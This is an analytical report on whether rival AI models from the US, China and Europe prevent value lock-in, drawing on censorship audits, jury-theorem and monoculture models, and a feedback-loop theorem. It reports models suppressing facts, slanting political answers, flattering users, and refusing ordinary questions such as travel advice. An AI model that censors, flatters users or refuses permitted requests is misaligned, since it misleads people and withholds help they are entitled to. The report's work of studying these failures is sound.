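# Does a market of AI models from different countries guard against value lock-in?

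## What value lock-in means and how several models might prevent it

Value lock-in is an event that leaves powerful people and institutions with a narrow set of values that is very unlikely to widen again. Companies in the United States, China and Europe offer the public large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and answer questions in prose. Some researchers hope that a market of models from several countries would guard against lock-in, because no single company or government would supply everyone's answers.

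Models from different countries can give different answers to the same political question. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models whether China is justified in governing Tibet. They worded the question three ways and took the majority of each model's answers as its stance. GPT-5, from the American company OpenAI, answered that China is not justified all three times. DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of the same name, answered that it is all three times. A small, early model from the French company Mistral answered that China is justified under two of the wordings and that it is not under the third.

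A user who reads all three answers learns that the question is in dispute, which might not have been clear from any one of them. Counting the answers on each side is much less informative, because the result depends on which models are included. These three favour China's position by two to one, but replacing Mistral with Grok-3-mini, from the American company xAI, reverses the majority. Across all nine models the count was six to three against China, and seven of the nine came from American companies, including four from OpenAI.

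The European model is not neutral either. When asked who owns Crimea, GPT-5 and DeepSeek answered Ukraine, and Mistral's model answered Russia. Newer Mistral models have a similar problem. Desmarais (2026) reported in Euronews that the Institute of the Estonian Language put 75 questions to 60 models and judged all four Mistral models tested likely to use Russian propaganda. Sometimes asking more models adds nothing. All nine models in the study by Alali and colleagues answered that the Palestinians are oppressed, however the question was worded. Many people reject that answer, but a user who consulted all nine models would not have received a different one.

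### What counts as lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, from the research organisation Forethought, gives the standard definition of lock-in. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.) An important feature of humanity's long-term future locks in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability. This is the uncertainty of an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours, so our own ignorance alone does not count. Human extinction is one of the paper's examples.

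Global value lock-in is the special case of lock-in that concerns values. Powerful actors might end up adopting many different values before lock-in, but afterward they all hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. The term applies only to cases that last at least millions of years and substantially affect how good the future is.

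They considered a simpler definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, on which lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. They set it aside because it depends on who is able to change what, which is hard to judge when beings are designed to dislike certain changes. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a society that rashly fixes its current best guess from one that has reflected for a long time, remains open to argument and is unlikely to change its mind. Lock-in is therefore not necessarily bad, and they think it might be good to make some things, such as basic human rights, last.

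In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition of lock-in he knows of, but he still finds the word awkward. "Lock-in" suggests that change is impossible, whereas in some of the central cases the people in power could change society but never do. It also suggests a fixed state. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the arrival of superintelligence, the winner's system of government might change a great deal over the centuries, and the future could still depend on which country had won. MacAskill also sees no sharp line between lock-in and milder effects, because "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction are matters of degree. He therefore uses the phrase "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily have failed to occur, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's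 lifetime, and that change how good we should expect the future to be.

For a market of chatbots, it is more useful to treat lock-in as a matter of degree, because nobody is likely to observe the moment when values lock in. The question is then whether having several models makes values less likely to narrow, or makes them narrow more slowly.

On either account, lock-in depends on the variety of values that powerful actors hold, which the number of actors does not determine. Fifty companies could sell fifty models in a world of complete lock-in if the companies and the governments behind them all drew their values from the same small set. One of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's examples of lock-in in general involves many actors. Independent groups set off to settle space in different directions, and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. MacAskill adds that single countries could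 fix their own values through institutions that AGI enforces, even without a world hegemon. Conversely, a country with one dominant chatbot has not reached lock-in if its leaders and citizens can still change their minds and replace the chatbot.

Having several AI models to choose from presumably matters for lock-in because models influence the people who use them. Voters, officials and executives ask models for advice. If they all ask the same one, their views may drift towards its views, and later models then learn from what those people write, which reinforces the drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system when they saw richer and happier societies abroad. A foreign model might have a similar effect on a small scale by keeping a rival outlook available.

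### How values get into a model

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage can influence the model's values. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and it picks up the attitudes common in that text along with grammar and facts. Censorship of the text can affect even models whose developers are not subject to censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which Western models avoided topics prohibited in China if the question was in simplified Chinese characters, the script of the mainland, but not if it was in traditional characters.

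In the next stage, post-training, people judge sample answers, or other models judge them using a list of written principles. Further training then pushes the model towards the preferred answers. Much of what a model refuses to discuss, and many of the values it expresses, come from this stage.

Finally, the company that runs the service can put controls around the finished model. It can add hidden instructions to every conversation, and it can add filters, which are separate programs that inspect the question or the answer and block it. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders, seems to show a filter at work. When the group's testers asked DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates, it named several scientists. Then the letters "Liu" appeared, the start of the dissident Liu Xiaobo's name, and the entire text vanished. The model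 had evidently been about to give the name, so something outside it probably erased the text.

Noels and colleagues use such clues to tell the stages apart. They treat an error message, or one stock sentence in reply to many different questions, as the sign of a filter, and they attribute refusals that vary in wording to training. Their results suggest that filters are not unique to Chinese models. Of the 14 models they studied, only DeepSeek and Google's Gemini returned error messages, and Gemini with its default safety settings returned them far more often than DeepSeek.

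The distinction between filters and training matters for open-weight models, whose files the public can download and modify. Anyone who runs such a model themselves avoids the original service's filters but still gets the behaviour the model learned in training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan, cites a finding that DeepSeek's R1 model shows censorship-like behaviour in several languages, and that this behaviour carries over to models distilled from R1, meaning models trained on its outputs.

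### What makes models jurisdictionally distinct

Two models are jurisdictionally distinct if their developers answer to different governments and laws. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require anyone who offers such a service to the public to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it and correct the model by further training, so the rules apply to the model itself as well as to any filter on its output. The American federal government requires less. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) tells agencies to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In the official text in the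 Federal Register (2025), the president adds that the government should be hesitant to regulate models on the private market. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, describes the European Union's AI Act as emphasising transparency and individual rights.

A model's answers depend on the location of its host, the company whose computers run it, as well as on the law in its developer's home country. The Chinese rules cover services to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a copy of a Chinese model on an American server. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) found at least 16 hosts headquartered outside China that offer DeepSeek's latest model, including Amazon. Conversely, China approved Apple's AI features for launch there on the condition that Apple build in Qwen, a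 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to the advocacy group Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026).

Users may therefore learn little from a brand name about where an answer comes from. CBS News reported in October 2026 that American firms such as Airbnb and Uber use Qwen. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* counts 151,448 models that other developers have derived from it. Someone comparing two products with different names could be using the same base model in both.

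The language of a question can also affect the answer, even when the developer and service are the same. Reporters at the German broadcaster DW asked DeepSeek four political questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. It did not answer three of them in Chinese but answered all four at length in English, although one of the English answers disappeared within two seconds.

Models from different jurisdictions do not necessarily hold different views. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, had four models vote on 5,555 United Nations resolutions. On the resolutions since 2001, DeepSeek's estimated position was closer to France's than to that of any other permanent member of the Security Council, including China. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests that would shift power between countries and found that, contrary to its hypothesis,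 a model's bias did not follow its developer's country. Jurisdiction determines which government can give a developer orders, but how the developer's model answers has to be measured.

### Suppressed facts, slanted framing and moral outlook

People who consult a second model may want to correct for three different problems, the simplest of which is a suppressed fact. When HRIC asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, what happened in China on June 4, 1989, the day of the Tiananmen massacre, the model suggested changing the topic. It also declined to evaluate Xi Jinping, though it evaluated Donald Trump directly and in detail. A user needs only one good source to recover a suppressed fact, however many others withhold it. Almost any model without the same restriction will do, and the user can check its account against the historical record.

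Slanted framing is harder to catch than suppression, because each sentence may be defensible. Global Voices' *'Let's talk about something else'* (2025) recorded that ChatGPT, when asked whether Taiwan is a country, distinguished the island's independence in practice from its disputed legal status. When DW asked about Taiwan's political parties, DeepSeek answered in Chinese with a slogan about national rejuvenation. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a study of how people rank models, lists propagandistic framing and the evasion of historical events as separate faults in its instructions to automatic judges. A second model helps against slant mainly by showing what the first left out, which the user still has to weigh.

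Models also differ in moral outlook. When Alali and colleagues asked nine models whether religion should play a role in social life and politics, Grok-3-mini and Mistral's model answered yes and the other seven answered no. The researchers note that there is no straightforward way to fact-check a normative claim. Some philosophers hold that moral questions have true answers, but even if they are right, there is no agreed record in which a user could look them up. Disagreement between models over values therefore mainly shows a user that a question is contested, though it may also supply arguments the user had not met. The user cannot tell whether a model is right from its agreement or disagreement with the others.

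To measure silent omissions in descriptions of politicians, Noels and colleagues needed a standard for what a model ought to mention. They had no better one, so they used whatever 80 percent of the models mentioned. They concede that their panel was mostly Western, which may have led them to overstate omissions by the non-Western models. A user who goes with the majority of chatbots also treats the majority as the standard, usually without noticing. The researchers nonetheless recommend developing regionally and ideologically diverse models over strict regulation.

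That recommendation can still hold despite the difficulty, because guarding against lock-in only requires that more than a few values keep their supporters among people who have power, not that anyone identify the correct ones. Even this depends on more than the existence of several models.

### Four conditions for the safeguard

Having several models can help prevent value lock-in only if the models differ in the values they express. If an American, a Chinese and a European model express the same moral outlook, a user who switches between them still encounters only that outlook.

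The models' errors must also be at least partly independent. Models can give different answers about Tibet and still share blind spots, since developers train them on overlapping text and on one another's outputs. Researchers use the term "correlated errors" for mistakes that models make together more often than independent models would. Where these are common, agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right.

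People must then compare the models and respond sensibly to what they find. This requires triangulation, which means putting one question to several models and comparing the answers to judge them. Using more than one provider's model, or multi-homing, is not enough, because a programmer may use one model for code and another for email and never put the same question to both. The safeguard also depends on users not simply keeping the answer that flatters an opinion they already hold.

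Last, the rival models must stay available. A government can ban foreign models, as the Chinese rules allow when a foreign service does not comply, and consolidation can leave too few providers with competitive models. This condition is the most directly relevant to lock-in, because a safeguard that works for ten years and then disappears may only delay the narrowing.

The safeguard fails if any one of the four conditions fails. Even when all four hold, they protect only people who consult the models. The definition of lock-in concerns the values of powerful actors, who may get their advice elsewhere or instruct the developers themselves.

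## Formal models of many sources, shared errors and feedback

The argument for asking several models instead of one goes back to a jury theorem that the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and every source has the same chance of giving the right one. If that chance is above one half and the sources err independently, the majority is right more often than any single source, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the number of sources grows.

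With three independent sources that are each right 70 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time. But if each source is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 35.2 percent of the time, so on questions that most models get wrong, a majority vote is less reliable than a single source.

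Now suppose that in 60 percent of cases the three sources give one common answer, perhaps because they all learned it from the same web pages, and that they answer independently in the rest. The common answer is right 70 percent of the time, so the majority is right in 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 78.4 ≈ 73.4 percent of cases. The shared answers remove more than half of the gain from asking three sources. Adding more sources could raise the majority's accuracy to at most 82 percent, whereas with fully independent sources it would approach certainty.

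If three independent sources agree, their answer is right about 93 percent of the time. If the sources instead share a common answer in 60 percent of cases, an answer they agree on is right only about 75 percent of the time, little better than asking one source. They also agree twice as often, in 75 percent of cases instead of 37 percent. Shared errors therefore make agreement more common but less informative. A user who sees only the answers cannot tell whether the sources are independent, and so has to guess how far to trust them.

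Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of sources, the number of independent sources that would carry as much information. For n equally accurate sources whose errors have correlation r, it is n/(1 + (n − 1)r). The formula comes from comparing the variance of an average of n correlated estimates with that of an average of independent ones. With r = 0.6, as in the example above, the effective number is 3/2.2, or about 1.4, for three sources and less than 1.7 for a hundred, because it can never exceed 1/r. The formula strictly applies to averages of numerical estimates, so it is only a guide for yes-or-no answers. Still, real models do make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance.

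*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies the worst case, in which every model fails on the same input. If a training method produces a model that errs on some input with probability q, and k developers each use the method on independent data, all k models err on that input with probability q^k. With q = 0.3 and three developers, that is 2.7 percent. If the developers share one dataset, the probability can be as high as q, which is 30 percent in this example.

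The remedy depends on why the method errs. Some errors come from chance events during training, and retraining on the same data can produce a model that gets the input right. Other errors come from the data. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a small group of qualified applicants who do not appear in the data. Every model may reject them, however accurate it is on everyone else, and only more data can fix that. A moral outlook that few people have written about online could similarly disappear from every model, whatever country the developer is in.

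*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), which concerns AI systems that do research, recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. It also recommends recording each reviewer's assessment before it sees the others'. A user who pastes one chatbot's answer into another and asks whether it is correct does not follow this second recommendation, because the second chatbot sees the first one's answer before giving its own.

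### What competition did for newspapers

Condorcet's theorem treats errors as accidents, but owners and governments may want a source to mislead. *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) describes three ways in which having more independently owned news outlets can limit this supply-side bias. A government that wants to suppress a story has to stop every outlet that might print it. Owners with different politics are unlikely to suppress the same things. Outlets that compete for stories also have a reason to invest in accurate reporting.

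This reasoning applies well to suppressed facts. Chinese rules bind developers such as Moonshot, but not OpenAI in the United States or Mistral in France.

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, model bias that customers want. They assume that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant stories to please them. When readers share a belief, competition lowers the price of newspapers but does not make them more accurate. Every paper slants the same way, because one that told readers they were wrong would lose them to a rival. When readers disagree, the papers divide the market and slant towards opposite extremes, but someone who read all of them could still piece together an unbiased account. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that variety among readers improves accuracy more than competition itself does.

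If that holds for chatbots, rival models will do little about a prejudice that most users share, even if the models come from different countries. The more comforting result, that someone who reads every newspaper could assemble an unbiased account, also looks weaker for chatbots. A newspaper prints one edition for all its readers, so a conservative who buys a left-wing paper gets a left-wing slant. A chatbot can adapt its answer to the person asking. If several chatbots all flatter the same user, consulting all of them does not give that user an unbiased account.

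Chicago Booth's *Truth in Media*, a summary of Gentzkow and Shapiro's essay by their university, raises two more doubts about competition. Market pressure can lead to cuts in reporting, and falsehoods can last a long time in a fiercely competitive press.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) reach a more optimistic result in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They consider a user who consults several models, none of which has quite her aims. They represent aims with a utility function, which scores each action in each state of the world. They assume that some weighted mixture of the models' utility functions, plus a constant, comes close to her own. In their example, a doctor chooses between drugs with the help of models sponsored by the drugs' manufacturers. Each model values the patient's health but also gets a bonus when the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Since every drug has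 exactly one manufacturer, the average bonus is the same whichever drug she chooses, so the average of the models' utility functions ranks the drugs exactly as she does.

Collina and colleagues prove that if the condition holds and a perfectly aligned model could have led the user to her best action, competition also leads her to it in equilibrium, when no provider can do better by changing its own model alone. In another version, the user tries all the models and then signs up with the best one. She again does about as well as with an aligned model, so under these assumptions the threat of losing her is enough to produce this result, and she doesn't need to keep comparing answers.

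They also tested whether such mixtures exist. They wrote a prompt to stand in for a person, had a language model reword it 100 times to create imperfect copies, and compared the copies' judgments of 1,000 ethical scenarios with the original's. The best mixture matched the original substantially better than any single copy did. The same was true when they compared language models' answers to opinion polls with real people's.

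The condition is easier to meet when models differ more, which favours a market with models from several countries. A pro-American and a pro-Chinese slant might cancel out, like the drug companies' bonuses. But no mixture cancels a leaning that all providers share, such as an interest in keeping users talking. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) adds that general claims about equilibria among competing persuaders are delicate, and therefore uses a single persuader in a much simpler setting. More importantly for lock-in, the user's aims are fixed in Collina and colleagues' model. It shows how she might get what she already wants, but leaves out the possibility that the AI models change what she wants.

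### When everyone picks the best adviser

Even if good alternatives exist, each person may have reason to choose the same one. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that this can make the group's decisions worse, even if the shared adviser is more accurate than any alternative. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the human evaluators err independently. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

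If two firms hire using the same algorithm, the firm that hires later gets the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own evaluator, it would often get that evaluator's first choice, and the evaluator would not share the algorithm's mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan turn this into a theorem by making two assumptions. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on each list is better on average than the second candidate on the same list. The second is that the firm that hires later does better when the other firm's ranking is less accurate. They prove that for any level of human accuracy, there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever the other does, although both firms would do better if both used people.

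The losses in their examples are small. With three candidates and one common kind of random error, the firms' total benefit is about 4 percent lower than with human evaluators. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average benefit is 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under another standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm does no harm.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when firms choose their advisers selfishly, the result is at least half as good as the best possible assignment of advisers to firms. This holds for any number of firms and advisers, provided every adviser is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Without that condition, the loss has no limit. Political slant could violate it, since a slanted adviser may reliably rank some options the wrong way round.

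The comparison with chatbots is loose, because two citizens can hold the same true belief without getting in each other's way, whereas two firms cannot hire the same person. The hiring model fits better when society gains from people trying different things, as in research or public policy. In those areas, a population that sensibly relied on the best AI model might overlook options that a worse but independent adviser would have found.

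### The Lock-in Hypothesis

The advisers in these formal models never learn from the people they advise. Language models do, because developers train new versions on text and feedback from people who may have used the old ones. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this feedback loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs. They use "lock-in" for any set of ideas that becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. This definition is much easier to meet than one that requires values to stay narrowed for millions of years.

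In their mathematical model, N agents estimate an unknown number, such as the true rate of a disease. In every round, each agent makes a new observation with some random error. The agent's private belief is the average of its own observations, and its confidence in that average grows by the same amount each round. Each agent also has an aggregate belief, which combines its private belief with what other agents report, giving more weight to reports made with more confidence.

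A trust matrix records who listens to whom. It is a square table W in which the entry in row i and column j is the weight agent i gives to agent j's reported confidence. Zero means that i ignores j, one half means that i counts j's confidence at half its stated value, and one means that i takes it at face value. If p is the list of private confidences and q the list of aggregate ones, the update rule is

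q(next round) = p(next round) + W × q(this round).

The rule has agents treat every report as new, independent evidence, a mistake that people could easily make in real life. But the language model's reports to a user already include the user's own earlier opinion, so the user counts that opinion twice. The model then learns the inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone.

Whether the echoed confidence keeps growing depends on the spectral radius of W, the factor by which repeatedly applying the matrix eventually multiplies confidence in each round. If the spectral radius is below 1, the echoes die away and every agent's belief converges on the truth with probability 1. If it is above 1, at least one agent's belief has probability zero of converging on the truth. (The theorem as printed refers to the private averages, but those always converge on the truth. The proof concerns the aggregate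 beliefs.) Convergence fails above 1 because confidence from echoes grows exponentially, while evidence from observations only grows steadily. After enough rounds, a new observation hardly moves anyone, and the errors in the early observations remain permanently.

In a system of one language model and N − 1 users who do not talk to one another, the model gives each user weight λ1, which represents how strongly it learns from people, and each user gives the model weight λ2. The model adds up the users' confidence, each multiplied by λ1, and each user takes in λ2 times the total. One round trip from the users to the model and back therefore multiplies confidence by (N − 1)λ1λ2. The spectral radius is the square root of this product, because the trip takes two steps, so both pass the lock-in threshold of 1 at the same point. With 100 users and one model, weights just above 0.1 are enough for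 lock-in. In numerical tests with 15 runs per setting, beliefs converged on the truth when (N − 1)λ1λ2 was 0.9 and on a false value in every run when it was 1.1.

Lock-in happens so easily here because the language model adds up its users' confidence. If it instead averaged their views, as an opinion poll does, and gave each of the N − 1 users a weight of 1/(N − 1), the product would be λ2. Lock-in would then require users to trust the model more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to discount each voice in a large crowd, and that a poll of millions may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. The theorem also doesn't establish how far the final belief is from the truth. In a large population the early errors partly cancel, so people could become unshakeably confident in something that is nearly right. They would be much further off if they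 had all started with the same prejudice.

### A simulation and a year of ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop with a language model. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the late Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not retiring. The same model also played an authority that the simulated people took to be an expert, although it got its views from theirs. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and updated their opinions. Opinions on Ginsburg began in two camps and were tightly bunched after 200 rounds. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale.

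The result shows that the loop can produce convergence without anyone intending it, but the instructions made convergence likely. The authority had to choose one of the existing beliefs, and each simulated person had to take an unambiguous stance in under ten words without calling the issue complex. No new evidence arrived. One model also played every part, so the simulated people probably responded to the same arguments in similar ways.

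Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT through another website over a year. They used a language model to extract the concepts mentioned in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They measured diversity mainly by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be in the tree. They focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

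They first asked whether the diversity of users' messages fell over time. It fell among GPT-4 users. Among GPT-3.5-turbo users, the diversity of value-laden concepts rose by a statistically significant amount. Diversity also rose on two of their five other measures, although it fell when they counted all concepts in all conversations. They suggest that users may have moved specialised tasks from one model to the other, but concede that this would not explain such a large difference in value-laden concepts. They also mention that people may be discovering more of what chatbots can do.

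They then asked whether the trend in diversity turned downwards when a new version of a model replaced the old one. Most other influences on what people talk about change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day of the switch would suggest that the switch caused it. On the main measure, they found a significant downward bend at all three switches for which they had data. Another measure showed a rise at one of the three, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. When they followed the most active 1 percent of users individually, all six measures suggested that updates reduced diversity, but only two of the results were significant. Among less active users, diversity rose the more they used the chatbot, though people who found it unhelpful may have stopped using it.

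Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. An update might change which tasks people bring to a chatbot without changing their opinions. The measure would also miss a convergence of views if people kept discussing the same range of topics. And since everyone in the data was using models from one company, we cannot tell from the data whether competitors would have helped.

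### Several models in one loop

Qiu and colleagues apply their theorem to only one language model, but the theorem holds for any trust matrix. This report extends their example to K identical models and M identical users who do not talk to one another. Suppose M is 100 and both trust weights are 0.12. With one model, a round trip multiplies confidence by 100 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44, so the population locks in.

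Now suppose three models divide the market. Each user splits their trust equally and gives each model a weight of 0.04. Each model also gives each user a weight of 0.04, because it sees only a third of what people write. A round trip through one model multiplies confidence by 100 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16. The total for all three models is 0.48, and beliefs converge on the truth.

Both halves of the division are necessary. If users split their trust but every model still learns from everyone at full weight, the total is 3 × 100 × 0.12 × 0.04 = 1.44, the same as with one model. If users also trust each of the three models as fully as they would a single one, the total rises to 4.32. People are therefore worse off with three chatbots than with one if they treat the three as independent sources when all have learned from the same public.

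The models may also learn from each other, since developers train on other models' outputs and on web pages that other models wrote. Suppose the three models that divide trust and learning each give the other two a weight of 0.3. Let m be a model's confidence, u a user's, and x the factor by which both grow each round in the long run. A model takes in 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 times m from the other models and 100 × 0.04 = 4 times u from the users, so xm = 0.6m + 4u. A user takes in 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 times m, so xu = 0.12m. Together these give x² − 0.6x − 0.48 = 0, whose largest root is about 1.05. This root is the spectral radius, whereas 1.44, 0.48 and 4.32 are squared spectral radii.

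| Arrangement with 100 users | Round-trip factor | Spectral radius | Where beliefs settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.44 | 1.20 | On a falsehood |
| Three models, only trust divided | 1.44 | 1.20 | On a falsehood |
| Three models, trust and learning divided | 0.48 | 0.69 | On the truth |
| Three models, each with full trust and full learning | 4.32 | 2.08 | On a falsehood |
| Trust and learning divided, but models learn from each other | – | 1.05 | On a falsehood |

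The last arrangement crosses the threshold once the weight between models exceeds 0.26, and beliefs then freeze. It is still much less harmful than having one model, because beliefs reflect far more evidence before they freeze. An observation made twenty rounds after the first has about a third of the first one's influence on the final belief when three models learn from each other, compared with only about 3 percent when there is one model.

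The calculation also gives 0.48 if the 100 users split into three equal groups, each using only its own model, which learns only from that group. Users in this case never compare models, so triangulation adds nothing in this framework, and the benefit of having several models comes from keeping the feedback loops small.

An experiment with actual language models gives some support to dividing the loop. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. They trained each copy on its share, pooled the text the copies produced, and divided the pool among them for the next round. After each of ten rounds, they measured how well the models predicted genuine Wikipedia text. The single model was best at first because it had the most data, but it deteriorated quickly.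 The group of 16 started badly and improved. Over all ten rounds, four models did best on average. The advantage of diversity grew with larger models and more text.

Hodel and West's models learned entirely from one another's pooled output, and having several of them still helped. This is compatible with the calculation above, in which learning from each other pushes three models over the threshold, because the two measure different things. Different models can correct one another's random errors, which improves their predictions, but people who mistake the models' repetition of one another for independent confirmation become overconfident. The experiment had no human users, so it could not show this overconfidence.

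Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, do include people in their model, and find that the speed at which an AI learns from them matters. Each person starts with one piece of evidence and then repeatedly averages their opinion with those of their contacts. An AI system also averages people's opinions and reports the result back to them. People talk mostly to members of their own group, so the larger group's views count for too much even without AI. A developer can try to correct this by choosing how much weight the AI gives each group, but does not know exactly how divided the society is or how much each group relies on the AI. If the AI updates slowly, a range of weights gives better results in every plausible case than having no AI. If it updates too fast, essentially no weights do, because the AI keeps absorbing distortions it has just helped to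 spread.

Acemoglu and colleagues then replace the single system with local ones, each of which learns about one topic from the group that knows it first-hand. On every topic, the local systems make people's beliefs more accurate than they would be without AI. Replacing them with one global system makes beliefs less accurate on at least one topic. National models might work like these local systems if each learned about its own country from the people who live there. Censorship would undermine this, because a Chinese model cannot pass on what Chinese citizens know about their government if developers have to remove it. The researchers leave for future work the case closest to today's market, in which there are several global systems with different training weights.

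### What the feedback calculations leave out

The weights in the K-model calculation are invented, and nobody has measured how strongly a real model learns from its users in these terms. The calculation is also linear, so people give each source the same weight whatever it tells them, and triangulation has no effect. A sensible person who saw three models contradict one another would become less sure of all three, but in the calculation their confidence still rises. If disagreement made people trust chatbots less, triangulation could push the spectral radius back below 1, although agreement produced by shared training data would then push it up.

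The theorem also concerns a fact with a true value that agents keep observing, such as the rate of a disease. New observations pull their beliefs towards that value unless echoed beliefs outweigh them. Whether religion should have a role in politics cannot be measured in the same way. If that question has no true answer, a society cannot settle on a false one, and the theorem cannot show that converging was a mistake. Double counting could still happen. People might take a chatbot's moral opinion as independent support for a view that it had learned from them, and become less willing to listen to anyone who disagreed.

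## Tests of political answers from models made in different countries

Researchers audit models from different countries by asking them the same questions and comparing their answers. Most audits so far concern China, because Chinese models are the main rivals to American ones and Chinese law requires developers to restrict political content. Researchers have found clear differences in answers about Taiwan and Xinjiang, but almost none on some economic questions. The language of a question can affect the answer as much as the model's country of origin.

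### How often Chinese models refuse

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, from Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site in 2015. Each model answered every question in up to 100 separate conversations.

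When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of them, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 percent. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even after Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

Some answers were false. One Chinese model described the dissident Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for OpenAI's models. But the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was 8.3 percent, within OpenAI's range, so fewer of the Chinese models differed from OpenAI's in accuracy than in refusals.

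Chinese models might refuse more often for reasons other than the law. Chinese web text may lack the information after decades of censorship, or the models may be weaker. Pan and Xu tested the first explanation by asking the questions in English as well. If gaps in Chinese text were the whole problem, the Chinese models should have done about as well as the American ones in English. They refused less often in English, but the drop was much smaller than the gap between the Chinese and American models.

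To test the second explanation, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 of the 145 questions, on less sensitive topics that people in China can discuss or look up, such as regulations and top leaders. A model that refuses because it is weak should refuse these too. But the Chinese models refused far fewer of them, and their answers were about as long as the American models'.

Deliberate restriction is therefore the most likely explanation, though Pan and Xu stress that their comparison does not prove it. ChatGLM, which came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, refused least often of the four models. That fits the explanation, but ChatGLM's academic origins might have made it more open regardless of the rules.

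The percentages do not measure how often an ordinary user meets a refusal, because most of the questions concern things the government is known to suppress. Models do sometimes refuse ordinary questions, however. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

### Newer models answer more often

The models Pan and Xu tested date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer Chinese models behave differently. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), written for the evaluation company Vals AI, compared 25 models on hundreds of sensitive, open-ended questions. DeepSeek's latest model still refused many of them. The other recent Chinese models rarely refused, but often endorsed the Chinese government's official position.

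Some of them also criticised the government. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, whether China violates human rights, it answered yes and added that the United Nations, journalists and several governments had documented the violations extensively.

Ozerov scored each answer from −1 to +1 for "pro-China lean". An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, presented the government favourably by the standards of a Western liberal democrat, or sided with government authority on a question of values. This definition is broad enough that it could include a true statement that matches Beijing's position, or a moral view that many people outside China share.

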